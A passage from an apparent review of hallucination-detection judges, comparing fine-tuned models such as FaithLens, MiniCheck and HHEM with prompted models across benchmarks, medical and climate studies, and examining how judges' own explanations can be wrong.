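Si and colleagues built FaithLens and also chose the prompts for its rivals. An earlier test by Seo and colleagues suggests that the choice of prompts could matter a great deal. It covered several of the same models and used a cleaned collection that included a few datasets Si and colleagues left out. MiniCheck scored almost the same in both tests, but the two prompted models scored much lower in Si and colleagues' test.

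| Model | Type | Macro-F1, Seo and colleagues | Macro-F1, Si and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (7B) | fine-tuned | 81.2 | 80.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | prompted | 86.0 | 82.6 |
| o1 | prompted | 85.4 | 76.8 |

The missing datasets may explain some of the difference, but only if they were unusually easy for o1 and no easier than average for MiniCheck. It is more likely that the prompts, or the examples given with them, were different. If a better prompt raised GPT-5.2's score by even a quarter of the points o1 lost, GPT-5.2 would lead FaithLens by nearly two points.

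Prompts may also help explain why two teams reached opposite conclusions about whether MiniCheck or GPT-4o performs better. GPT-4o scored higher on both balanced accuracy and macro-F1 in Tamber and colleagues' test, while MiniCheck led by 4.6 points of macro-F1 in Si and colleagues' test. The test sets overlap only partly, so differences in the material could also explain the disagreement.

FaithLens, which an organisation can run on one graphics processor, still came close to a leading commercial model released in the same month. But the result supports only the claim that the two are roughly equal on the prompts that Si and colleagues used.

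### Small general models that reason

Huang and Lane assembled 6,461 examples from six datasets in which people had marked the hallucinated words. The examples include summaries, translations, biographies, answers to questions and overviews of structured records. Huang and Lane labeled a sentence as hallucinated if it contained any marked words, then compared those labels with each judge's verdicts. The table gives the average F1 across six kinds of task.

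| Judge | Type | F1 on hallucinated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, with reasoning | prompted | 69.1 |
| LettuceDetect | fine-tuned | 63.8 |
| Llama-2-13B trained on RAGTruth | fine-tuned | 63.8 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | fine-tuned | 63.2 |
| Qwen3 (4B), with reasoning | prompted | 63.1 |
| AlignScore | fine-tuned | 59.5 |
| FAVA | fine-tuned | 54.0 |
| Qwen3 (4B), without reasoning | prompted | 50.4 |
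| PsiloQA | fine-tuned | 48.4 |

GPT-5 mini scored 5.3 points higher than the best fine-tuned judges. The Qwen3 result may matter more to anyone deciding whether to train a judge. Qwen3, an open model with 4 billion parameters and no training as a judge, matched the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck when it reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, it scored nearly 13 points lower. Small general models have evidently caught up with some older fine-tuned judges, but the comparison did not include FaithLens, which also reasons.

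The RAGTruth-trained Llama-2 was the only fine-tuned judge that beat GPT-5 mini at locating the exact hallucinated words, with an F1 of 51.8 compared with 49.8. LettuceDetect scored 48.2. But 41% of the benchmark's examples also come from RAGTruth, and the Llama-2 judge was much weaker on the rest.

Even GPT-5 mini scores low on exact words, partly because people and models mark different amounts of text around the same error. Its marks overlapped with 75% of the passages that the raters marked (7,542 of 10,066). Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 examine the passages that GPT-5 mini missed completely, and it attributed 64% of them to labelling errors. No person checked those verdicts, so the true share could be quite different.

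The scores here probably understate how well a prompted judge could do at the end of 2026. The most capable prompted judge in any of these comparisons is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and general models have improved a great deal since. GPT-5 mini was already more than a year old when *SHAM-Bench* appeared in October 2026, and it was never OpenAI's strongest model. Fine-tuned judges can also benefit from progress in general models if developers train them from newer base models, as the gap between FaithLens and MiniCheck suggests.

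### Inserted errors and natural errors

HAD-14B has the highest score in the first table, 89.1%, but on a much easier test. *HAD* uses a test set of 1,124 outputs with inserted errors and 1,124 correct ones. Because the halves are equal, accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy here, so the choice of measure does not explain the high score.

The test favors HAD-14B because it matches the model's training data. GPT-4o inserted the errors in both, using the same 11 definitions and the same method. HAD-14B was trained on about 60,000 such errors, while the judges it was compared with were trained on none. Most faithfulness judges also don't check for some of the error types, such as writing in the wrong format or performing the wrong task. The low scores of the Lynx judge (63.8%) and prompted GPT-4o (63.1%) are therefore unsurprising.

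FaithBench contains errors that models made without being told to, and HAD-14B's balanced accuracy there was 51.9%, below GPT-4o's 56.3%. The version that gives only a yes-or-no verdict reached 57.7%, the highest score in the comparison, but Lynx was just one point behind. On 750 summaries, a gap that small could easily be chance. The 7-billion-parameter HAD model scored 44.6%, worse than guessing. (Tamber and colleagues' higher scores are not comparable, because they leave out the unclear cases.)

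The fall from 89.1% to 51.9% overstates the effect of natural errors, since FaithBench is also unusually difficult. HaluEval, an older benchmark, gives a fairer comparison because it includes both natural errors and errors written on request. HAD-14B was ten points more accurate than GPT-4o on HaluEval's summaries (81.4% to 71.4%), where ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated versions on request. It was slightly less accurate than GPT-4o (79.9% to 81.3%) on the general section, which consists of a model's ordinary replies to users.

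If a judge is advertised as about 90% accurate, developers should check where the errors in the test came from before comparing the judge with anything else.

### Agreement with doctors

Ordinary raters can check a news summary, but checking a medical one may take a doctor. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) compared model judges with radiologists. The "fine-tuning" in the title means changing the prompt and the rating scale, not training a judge, so the results are evidence about prompted judges.

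Six models each summarised the Russian-language records of 30 patients who had undergone abdominal CT scans, producing 180 summaries. Eighteen radiologists, working in groups of three, agreed on a rating for each summary, including whether it contained information that was not in the record. Six open models with 20 to 33 billion parameters then rated the same summaries.

Agreement on hallucination, measured with Kendall's W, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across the six judges and two versions of the prompt. A more detailed prompt raised agreement for three judges and lowered it for the other three. On relevance, the best judge reached 0.76.

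Kendall's W runs from 0 to 1. With only two raters, unrelated ratings give a W of about 0.5, and a W of 0 means that the raters ranked everything in opposite orders. If each figure compares one judge with the radiologists' joint verdict, as the design suggests, most of the judges did no better than chance. Actual agreement may be higher than these figures suggest, because yes-or-no ratings produce many ties, which lower W unless the calculation corrects for them.

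The individual cases are easier to interpret. In one, a judge passed a summary that had added alcohol abuse to a patient's history. In another, a judge wrongly reported that a chest X-ray from April 2025 was missing from the record. In a third, a judge flagged "NSCLC" (non-small-cell lung cancer) as an error because the record listed squamous cell carcinoma, which is a type of NSCLC. A judge did catch a summary that invented a cough and a fever for a patient who had come in with abdominal pain. Borisov and colleagues advise against using such judges to search for hallucinations in complex medical texts.

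One of the six judges, T-Pro 2.0, is a version of Qwen3-32B with further training on Russian text. It agreed with the radiologists more closely than Qwen3-32B did on overall quality, but not on hallucination, where it scored 0.47 and 0.42 on the two prompts, compared with 0.52 and 0.42 for Qwen3-32B. Better knowledge of Russian was apparently not enough to improve agreement on hallucination, though the extra training did not teach T-Pro to judge.

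*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from a more elaborate prompted system. GPT-4o coordinated seven copies of o3, each of which checked for one kind of medical error, such as an invented citation or an unsafe recommendation. The system was tested on 260 answers, about half of them hallucinated, and matched the reference labels 81.9% of the time. It caught 83.2% of the hallucinated answers, and 79.8% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated.

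Those answers were probably easier to tell apart than the radiology summaries. The hallucinated ones came from prompts already known to mislead GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the sound ones were near-ideal responses from a separate benchmark. A detector could classify many of them correctly by general quality, without finding the specific error. A doctor would more often need help finding one wrong detail in an otherwise good answer.

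The closest evidence for fine-tuned judges comes from Si and colleagues' tests on ExpertQA, a dataset in which specialists from many fields wrote the questions and assessed the answers. FaithLens had a macro-F1 of 79.6 and MiniCheck had 72.9, about seven and eight points below their respective averages over the 12 tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 82.6, which was 3.5 points below its average. These results suggest that expert material is harder for small judges, but a typical task among the 12 has little more than 100 examples, so each score could be off by about seven points either way.

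## Do the judges work on material unlike their training data?

Fine-tuned judges usually do worse on material unlike their training data. Accuracy has fallen most on claims that require combining several facts and on kinds of error missing from the training examples. Adding suitable training examples recovered much of the loss in several experiments, so narrow training sets seem to be a bigger problem than fine-tuning itself.

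### The argument that a judge becomes a classifier

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that fine-tuning a general language model on one task turns it into a "task-specific classifier", which fits its training data closely and no longer follows new instructions. They tested four judges of general answer quality, all built on Llama models from 2023, but no hallucination judges. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two answers, Prometheus grades one answer at a time, and Auto-J does both.

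The judges did well in the format they had trained on and often badly in another. JudgeLM matched the reference verdict on 82.4% of its own test pairs, close to GPT-4's 84.2%. Prometheus matched only 24.6% of the same verdicts when it had to choose between two answers, and 54.2% when it graded each answer separately. On Prometheus's test, JudgeLM's grades had a correlation of only 0.40 with the reference grades, compared with 0.86 for Prometheus and 0.74 for GPT-4.

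Huang and colleagues also tested the judges on LLMBar, a benchmark with four adversarial test sets that pair a correct answer with an incorrect one that looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. The fine-tuned judges chose correctly on 17–47% of pairs, depending on the judge and the set, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 was correct on 64–77%.

Huang and colleagues also tested hallucination detection, using HaluEval. Auto-J correctly judged 58% of answers to questions, 53% of summaries and 63% of dialogue replies, while GPT-4 scored 73%, 72% and 85%. Auto-J's accuracy hardly changed when they removed the instruction to look for hallucinations, so it was probably grading general quality. Since Auto-J was not trained to detect hallucinations, the experiment shows that a quality judge makes a poor hallucination judge, but it doesn't test how well a hallucination judge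 performs on new material.

To support the classifier argument more directly, they trained three new judges on each of the four datasets: a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdicts, the same model with a classification head, and an encoder about a twentieth of the size. The judges scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% respectively on JudgeLM's test, and agreed with one another much more than with GPT-4. The ability to write text apparently added very little. But models trained on the same labels should agree on similar test data whether or not they generalise, so the failures in new formats are better evidence for the argument.

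Fine-tuned judges and prompted models also differ less than the paper suggests. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%, but it also cut GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 75.8% to 64.9%.

*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) had already reported a narrower version of the problem. Judges trained without reference answers did poorly when the prompt included one, and judges trained with them did poorly when it didn't. Mixing the two formats in training reduced this "format bias", much as varied instructions made the judges in *ANAH* less sensitive to wording. Developers can therefore train a judge to handle more variations, but only those they think to include.

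### Claims that need several steps

A faithfulness judge always receives a source text and an output to check, so the format changes less than it did for these quality judges, but the difficulty of the claims can still change a lot. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) contains claims that require evidence from two to four Wikipedia articles. One claim is that the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART motor-racing season drives a Ford Fusion in a NASCAR series. To check it, a reader has to learn from one article that the rookie was Patrick Carpentier and from another what he drives.

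Seo and colleagues compared judges on HoVer and three other groups of examples from their cleaned collection. Their AggreFact group covers 11 datasets, mostly of summaries and answers. SciFact has scientific claims, and CoverBench has complex material, including financial tables and structured data. The table gives macro-F1 scores. Each prompted model received nine worked examples.

| Model | Type | AggreFact | SciFact | HoVer | CoverBench |
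|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | prompted | 85.4 | 93.2 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | prompted | 81.0 | 93.2 | 79.0 | 71.3 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | fine-tuned | 82.0 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), trained on ANLI only | fine-tuned | 80.8 | 86.5 | 75.6 | 58.5 |
| ClearCheck (8B) | fine-tuned | 81.1 | 87.5 | 81.0 | 66.0 |

MiniCheck was 3.4 points behind o1 on both AggreFact and SciFact, but 10.4 points behind on HoVer and 15.8 on CoverBench. Seo and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to complex reasoning. On CoverBench, unfamiliar tables and data formats may also have contributed. Some of the worked examples given to o1 came from a dataset of multi-step claims that Seo and colleagues had built, so o1 had some guidance on such claims.

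MiniCheck's training data may explain part of its weakness. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to extract the relationships between people, places and things in each source text, then counted how many connected relationships each supported claim relied on. Among claims from MiniCheck's document-first procedure, 71% relied on only one relationship and 6% on three or more. Among real model outputs in RAGTruth, 43–51% relied on one and 16–25% on three or more, depending on the task. The count leaves out claims from MiniCheck's claim-first procedure, which is designed to spread the evidence for each fact over two sentences, so the full training set is probably more complex than these figures suggest.

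A judge can also reach the right verdict without connecting the evidence. Lei and colleagues tested this with supported claims that need at least two sentences of evidence. They deleted a necessary sentence from the source text and ran the judge again. A judge that had relied on the complete evidence should then reject the claim. Three small versions of MiniCheck rejected only 34–38% of the claims they had accepted before the deletion. The matching FactCG models, which had trained on more multi-step claims, rejected 45–54%. The judges may have kept accepting the other claims because the remaining text made them sound plausible.

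### How ClearCheck learned from multi-step claims

Seo and colleagues built ClearCheck to see whether better training data would help. They used the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, to construct examples from Wikipedia:

1. The model extracts a fact from an article. From the article on computers, it might take "Computers can execute programs."
2. It writes a question about that fact, such as what a computer program is.
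3. It answers the question from another article, which states that a program is a set of instructions in a programming language.
4. After repeating these steps, it combines the facts into a statement that the collected articles support. A simple one would be that computers can execute instructions written in a programming language.
5. To make an unsupported example, the researchers remove some of the articles or change a detail in the statement.

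This produced about 25,000 examples. The researchers added them to 57,000 from ANLI, the existing entailment dataset, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the whole set. Training on the combined set instead of ANLI alone raised ClearCheck's score from 75.6 to 81.0 on HoVer, from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench, and by one point or less on the other two groups.

With 281 HoVer examples and 238 from CoverBench, each score could be off by five or six points, so either gain could be partly chance. A real effect is more likely because the larger gains came on the two sets that most need multi-step reasoning. ClearCheck also trained on more examples in total, and its new examples come from Wikipedia, as HoVer's do, but neither fact explains the CoverBench gain very well. Reasoning at the time of judging did not cause the gains, since ClearCheck scored the same whether it wrote out its reasoning or gave a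 verdict directly.

ClearCheck overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama on HoVer but remained five points behind it on CoverBench. Training on chains of Wikipedia facts probably teaches a model little about reading financial tables.

### Does FaithLens's HoVer result come from familiar questions?

FaithLens did better still on HoVer, where Si and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 82.9 on the cleaned examples, equal to GPT-5.2's and eight points above MiniCheck's. If HoVer were entirely new to FaithLens, this would be strong evidence that fine-tuned judges can handle unfamiliar material.

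HoVer and part of FaithLens's training data both come from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need evidence from more than one Wikipedia article, so HoVer was not entirely new to FaithLens. Of the 16,714 examples used in FaithLens's reinforcement-learning stage, 8,213 come from HotpotQA. Lei and colleagues built these examples by having a language model turn each question and its answer into a statement. For HoVer, Jiang and colleagues paid people to rewrite HotpotQA's questions and answers as claims.

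FaithLens and HoVer mostly used different parts of HotpotQA. FaithLens took questions from the training set, while HoVer used the development set and 5,000 training questions, about 12,000 in total. So at most around two-fifths of HoVer's original questions could also be in FaithLens's training data, and the real share is probably much smaller.

If a question appears in both HoVer and the training data, the simplest HoVer claims based on it could be nearly identical to a training statement, because Jiang and colleagues did not let the writers add or remove information when writing those claims. The three- and four-article claims would differ more, since the writers replaced names with descriptions from further articles. The clearest test would be to remove every shared question from the training data and then measure FaithLens's HoVer score again.

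Results for related models suggest that seeing HotpotQA in training is not enough to produce a high score:

| Model | HotpotQA-derived examples in training | Macro-F1 on HoVer |
|---|---|---|
| FactCG (435M) | yes | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), plain fine-tuning | yes | 76.2 |
| FaithLens without reinforcement learning | no | 76.9 |
| Full FaithLens | yes | 82.9 |

An 8-billion-parameter model trained with plain fine-tuning on all of Lei and colleagues' data, including the HotpotQA-derived examples, scored slightly lower than the FaithLens version trained without those examples. The full FaithLens score therefore probably depends on combining difficult examples with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the HoVer score by 6.0 points, compared with an average of 3.8 points across all 12 tasks.

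FaithLens is good evidence that a small judge can learn to check multi-step claims about Wikipedia. Its performance on other material is less certain, because Si and colleagues did not test it on CoverBench, where MiniCheck was weakest. On the Wikipedia claims, o1 scored higher than GPT-5.2, reaching 85.3 when prompted with worked examples.

### Moving to a travel company's data

Developers can also adapt an existing judge to a new field. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), three researchers at the travel company Expedia, tried this with an early version of HHEM. Their paper, *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, compares it with prompted models on two sets of customer-support chat summaries, one set of hotel-review summaries and one set of property descriptions.

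The company's real outputs contained too few hallucinations, so the researchers had GPT-4o insert them. It either changed a fact or added something absent from the source text. In one addition, it gave the correct price of a booking, then said this was roughly the cost of a new iPhone 14.

The researchers retrained HHEM twice on property descriptions, once with changed facts and once with additions. The next table shows how the version trained on additions scored 51 chat summaries, a different kind of text. Scores run from 1 (highly unfaithful) to 5 (highly faithful). A good judge should give scores close to 5 in the first column of results and close to 1 in the other two.

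| Judge | Type | Original summaries | Fact changed in every sentence | Addition in every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | prompted | 4.90 | 1.06 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | prompted | 4.92 | 1.12 | 1.27 |
| HHEM, retrained on additions | fine-tuned | 4.16 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| HHEM, original | fine-tuned | 4.25 | 1.55 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | prompted | 2.62 | 1.07 | 1.96 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | prompted | 5.00 | 4.65 | 4.35 |

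The original HHEM detected changed facts but was poor at detecting additions. Its score of 3.27 for summaries with an addition in every sentence is about 0.57 on HHEM's own scale from 0 to 1, if the researchers converted the scores in the simplest way. That is above the 0.5 cut-off on Vectara's leaderboard, so a typical summary of this kind would have passed. Retraining fixed this and lowered the average score for sound summaries by only 0.09.

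Retrained HHEM clearly beat the two smallest prompted models, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Haiku. It did not beat GPT-4, which was the best judge overall, or Llama 3.1 70B, which came second. Jing and colleagues conclude that a retrained HHEM "can outperform LLMs" in a particular field, but their results support this only for small prompted models.

HHEM's improvement carried over from property descriptions to chat summaries, but GPT-4o inserted the errors in both, so HHEM may have learned to recognise the kind of additions GPT-4o makes. Retraining with five passes through 400 sound and 400 hallucinated examples made the judge too strict, and Jing and colleagues got better results with three.

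### When two judges disagree about climate policy

Juhasz, Dutia and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Retrieval Augmented Generation for Climate Decision Making from Documents*, ran five judges on 15,403 answers about national climate laws and policies. The judges were HHEM, three prompted models and Lynx, which Patronus AI fine-tuned from Llama 3. One of the prompted models was Llama 3 itself.

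Lynx and prompted Llama 3 agreed at an F1 of only 0.47, with "hallucinated" as the positive label. F1 here measures overlap, so if each judge had flagged 1,000 answers, they would have had 470 in common. Juhasz and colleagues found this surprising and took it as a sign that fine-tuning had substantially changed the base model's verdicts.

The figure does not show which judge was worse. Fine-tuning may have corrected Llama 3's mistakes, introduced new ones, or done both. Finding out would take reliable human labels, but the researchers considered their own for faithfulness too noisy to use.

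Two judges can flag largely different answers even when both are fairly accurate. Suppose a set of 1,000 answers contains 100 hallucinations, and each judge catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 72 of the 900 sound answers. Each judge then has a balanced accuracy of 86%. If their mistakes are independent, both will flag about 64 of the hallucinated answers and 6 of the sound ones. They therefore share about 70 of the 152 flags each one raises, which gives an F1 of 0.46. The overlap is low because, when hallucinations are fairly rare, false alarms make up much of what each judge flags, and independent judges raise them mostly on different answers.

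High agreement can be just as misleading, because two general models may overlook the same errors. Prompted GPT-4o and Gemini agreed closely in this study. Juhasz and colleagues chose to run Lynx, HHEM and Gemini together and show users all three verdicts. Two or more warnings would indicate a serious problem with the answer.

### Newer writers, longer texts and other languages

A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the text. In a larger run of the climate study, HHEM's average faithfulness score was 0.71 for answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash and about 0.51 for answers from three other models. Lynx's averages for all four models were between 0.84 and 0.85. HHEM's average also fell from 0.61 to 0.44 when the prompt told the answering model to reason step by step, while Lynx's fell by only 0.01. The answers may have differed in faithfulness, but at least one judge was badly wrong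 about how much. A ranking of models by hallucination rate would depend heavily on which judge was used.

The four-way comparison by Tamber and colleagues points to a similar problem with an updated HHEM, which did 7 to 12 points worse on RAGTruth and TofuEval than on the older AggreFact summaries. GPT-4o did slightly better on the newer text. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck barely changed, so the drop is not common to all fine-tuned judges. The sets also differ in subject and labelling. Even the newest models that wrote the texts are at least two years old, so a developer would need new labels to know how well a judge works on the output of late-2026 models.

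Long source texts can exceed a judge's input limit. The HHEM version that Jing and colleagues used accepts 512 tokens, including the text under test, but their support chats averaged between 500 and 750. They split each chat into overlapping windows and kept the highest score. FactCG does much the same with chunks of 400 to 550 tokens. As with the judge from Belyi and colleagues, splitting can separate facts that are needed together to check a claim, and good multi-step training would then help little. The climate documents average 80 pages, but the judges checked each answer against a few retrieved passages, so the study did not test very long inputs.

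There is less evidence about how judges perform in languages they weren't trained on. Some of the climate documents were machine translations, but Juhasz and colleagues reported results by world region, not by original language. Arthana and colleagues trained and tested their judges in Indonesian, and the Russian radiology study by Borisov and colleagues used prompted judges. None of these studies trained a judge in one language and compared its verdicts with human labels in another. A developer who wants to use an English-trained judge on Indonesian or Russian text should have speakers of that language label a sample first.

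## Can the judge itself hallucinate?

A judge can hallucinate when it explains its verdict, because it is generating text about a source and can get that source wrong like any other language model. Most documented cases come from prompted judges. The main test of a fine-tuned judge's explanations, done for FaithLens, measured how useful they were, not how often they were false.

### Four failures

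The ferry example shows how these failures differ from an ordinary mistake. The source text gives 41,000 passengers for 2023 and 38,000 for 2024, when repairs closed the route for three months.

| Failure | Claim | The judge's response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a discrepancy that does not exist | The ferry carried 38,000 passengers in 2024. | "Hallucinated": the source text gives no figure for 2024. | wrong |
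| Citing evidence absent from the source | Passenger numbers fell because fares rose. | "Supported": the source text reports a fare rise in January. | wrong |
| Reaching the right verdict for an invented reason | Passenger numbers fell because fares rose. | "Hallucinated": the source text blames a strike. | right |
| Replacing the source with the judge's own knowledge | The ferry carried 38,000 passengers in 2024, a leap year. | "Supported": 2024 was a leap year. | wrong under a strict rule |

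In an ordinary misclassification, the judge might overlook the words "because fares rose" and pass the claim on the grounds that passenger numbers did fall. The verdict is wrong, but the judge has invented nothing. When a judge returns only a label, nobody can tell from a wrong label whether the judge invented something or just misclassified the claim.

A judge that reaches the right verdict for an invented reason still counts as correct in accuracy figures. Relying on outside knowledge is often harmless, as with the leap year, but it is a problem when the judge's knowledge is out of date or a company's documents deliberately differ from what is generally true.

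### Faulty reasoning that passed three checks

When Seo and colleagues cleaned their test collection, GPT-4o-mini reviewed explanations in which four prompted models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) contradicted a dataset's label. It used three separate prompts to check whether each explanation covered every part of the claim, led logically to the verdict, and made only sound inferences. In 344 examples, an explanation passed all three checks, but people then found that the model's verdict was wrong in 68 of them (20%).

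Another 159 examples were ambiguous. Of the 185 that had a clear answer, the model was wrong in 37%. Neither figure is a general error rate for judges, because every example was one where a model disagreed with a label. The result is more informative about automatic review, since GPT-4o-mini approved a good deal of faulty reasoning, though a stronger reviewer might have caught more of it. GPT-4o-mini also rejected about half of the roughly 700 conflicting examples, but people inspected only the ones it approved, so the number of sound explanations it rejected is unknown.

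The next table divides the 68 errors by type.

| Error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a detail | 32 | A claim describes the co-founder of a racing team as his father's "youngest son". GPT-4o confirmed only that he was a son, and passed the claim. |
| Misread the evidence | 25 | An article calls a lion "the hunter". The claim has a camera alerting the lion to "the hunter's presence". o3-mini took the hunter to be the photographer. |
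| Generalised too far | 6 | A transcript records that a council motion "carries". o3-mini accepted a claim that the vote was unanimous. |
| Made a numerical error | 5 | GPT-4o counted 13 vaccinated patients instead of 14 and rejected a correct figure. |

Missed details and misreadings account for 57 of the 68 errors. These are closer to ordinary misclassification than to invention, although they came with explanations convincing enough to pass review. In the numerical example, GPT-4o reported a discrepancy that does not exist. Five of 14 vaccinated patients caught malaria, as did all six who received a placebo, so the difference in infection rates was 1 − 5/14 = 0.643, as claimed. GPT-4o instead calculated 1 − 5/13 = 0.615.

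In the lion example, o3-mini's explanation first identifies the lion as "the hunter" and later says that the phrase clearly refers to the photographer. The check for logical coherence did not catch this contradiction.

Seo and colleagues usually treated the use of outside knowledge as a source of ambiguity, not as an error. For example, one claim was that the Araona language uses the Spanish "ñ". The document listed only the phonetic symbol ɲ, and o3-mini accepted the claim by using outside knowledge that the two correspond. Seo and colleagues classed about 32 claims as depending on outside knowledge.

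Without worked examples in the prompt, ten of the eleven prompted models accepted between 78% and 94% of these claims. The fine-tuned MiniCheck accepted 59%, and ClearCheck accepted 59% when it wrote out its reasoning and 69% when it did not. With nine worked examples, the prompted models' rates fell to between 38% and 81%. Fine-tuned judges therefore don't seem unusually prone to filling gaps from memory. The comparison is rough, because there are only 32 claims and each entered the set only if a prompted model had contradicted its label. A judge may also have accepted a claim because it overlooked the gap rather than filling it.

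### False reports about medical records

The six prompted judges in the radiology study by Borisov and colleagues both reported discrepancies that did not exist and missed real hallucinations. The judge that wrongly reported that a chest X-ray from April 2025 did not exist added that the record instead described one from May 2021. The judge that passed a summary with invented alcohol abuse missed another model's hallucination and gave the false explanation that everything in the summary came from the record.

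Borisov and colleagues report that both the summarising models and the judges had trouble with numbers and dates. The records were 2,000 to 4,600 words long, and the judges ran in compressed form on two consumer graphics cards, which may have made them less accurate. The published cases are examples, so they do not show how often these failures occur.

The judge that rejected "NSCLC" failed to apply a standard medical definition, which is the opposite of relying too much on its own knowledge. Telling a judge to ignore everything outside the source text would probably make such false alarms more common. A better instruction would let the judge use standard definitions but forbid it to add facts about the patient.

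### Whether the explanation gives the real reason

A judge's explanation can be true without being the reason for its verdict. In the radiology study, one judge rated the completeness of the same summary on four scales. It gave 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10, and pointed out the same shortcomings each time. Those shortcomings could not have determined the rating on their own, because it went from good to below average.

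In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found the reverse, with explanations changing while verdicts stayed the same. They asked five prompted open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to choose the better of two summaries. In most tests, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other by the same language model. They then added labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to older software. They swapped the labels in some trials and replaced them with meaningless badges in others.

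The judges substantially rewrote their explanations when the labels changed, even when their verdicts stayed the same, but a rewritten explanation is not necessarily false. The size of the change is also hard to interpret. Tapwal and colleagues report an average "drift" of 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how similar the explanations are in meaning. By their formula, a value that high would mean the two explanations were close to opposites, which is unlikely for two texts about the same summaries. The same measure gave 0.08–0.28 in their other experiments.

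The study's measure of whether explanations echoed the labels is more useful. When the verdict stayed the same, about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25–35% of Llama 3.1's leaned towards the label shown. The other three models' rates were 10% or less. Labels that had nothing to do with the summaries therefore influenced the explanations of at least two judges. The study tested preferences between summaries, so the rates may differ for judges that check one claim against a source text.

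A judge model's explanation can be coherent even when its verdict is wrong, so readers can't rely on the explanation to reveal the error. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, annotators read explanations and tried to infer which verdict each one supported. When the judge was wrong, they inferred its wrong verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct verdict from only 2%. These explanations covered less of the human raters' reasoning than explanations for correct verdicts did, but a user would not have the human reasoning to compare them with.

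### How useful are FaithLens's explanations, and are they true?

Si and colleagues rewarded FaithLens when its explanation led a weaker model to the right label, whether or not the explanation was true. In the ferry example, the explanation "the source text blames a strike" would probably lead the weaker model to reject the claim about fares, and so earn the reward.

The weaker model may also reach the right label without any help, and then even a useless explanation earns the point. Si and colleagues found signs of this problem when they replaced the weaker model with a much stronger one, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, and the quality score of FaithLens's explanations fell from 90.4 to 86.5. They suggest that the strong model could ignore incorrect explanations and still answer correctly, so bad explanations earned rewards. Using a weak model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since even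 a weak model gets easy claims right.

The quality scores come from GPT-4.1, which graded each explanation from 1 to 5 on three criteria. Si and colleagues converted the grades to percentages.

| Judge | Readability | Helpfulness | Informativeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 86.1 | 94.4 |
| FaithLens (8B) | 92.4 | 93.4 | 85.4 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 84.8 | 73.0 | 84.1 |
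| ClearCheck (8B) | 85.2 | 79.0 | 67.8 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), no further training | 75.3 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 71.9 |

FaithLens's score is impressive for its size, and GPT-5 mini gave it the same average when Si and colleagues used that model as an additional grader. The explanation reward contributed 5.7 of the 90.4 points. But none of the three criteria covers whether the explanation is true. GPT-4.1 had the source text, so it may have marked down some obvious inventions, but it wasn't instructed to look for them. The informativeness criterion even rewards details beyond those needed to justify the verdict, which gives FaithLens more chances to make a mistake.

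The instructions also told GPT-4.1 that the judge's verdict was correct, which was true because Si and colleagues graded only explanations of correct verdicts. They did this to make sure the explanations were correct and usable, but it excluded the cases in which false explanations are most likely. Of the four failures, the test could still have included correct verdicts with invented reasons, but it left out every false alarm and every claim that FaithLens had wrongly passed.

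There is also some doubt about how well models grade explanations. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared several open models' judgments with a legal expert's on whether extracts from court documents adequately explained the outcome of a case. Agreement was mostly no better than fair, with a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4, and the sample of 30 documents was too small for a reliable estimate. GPT-4.1 may be a better grader than those models, but Si and colleagues' human evaluation did not check its grades directly.

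In that evaluation, three university students compared FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 examples, ten from each test set. A majority vote decided each comparison.

| Criterion | FaithLens better | Tie | GPT-4o better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 15% | 63% | 23% |
| Helpfulness | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Informativeness | 47% | 41% | 12% |

The students found FaithLens's explanations more helpful and informative, but slightly less readable. They judged the explanations by the same three criteria as GPT-4.1, so they could still have preferred a fluent explanation with a false detail.

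In one published example, a claim mentioned the Lanham Act, a US trademark law that did not appear in the document. GPT-4o and o1 pointed this out. FaithLens also listed laws that the document did name, such as the Truth in Lending Act, which gave the reader something to check. To measure how truthful the explanations are, the researchers would need to check every such statement against the document, including in explanations of wrong verdicts.

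### Does fine-tuning raise or lower the risk?

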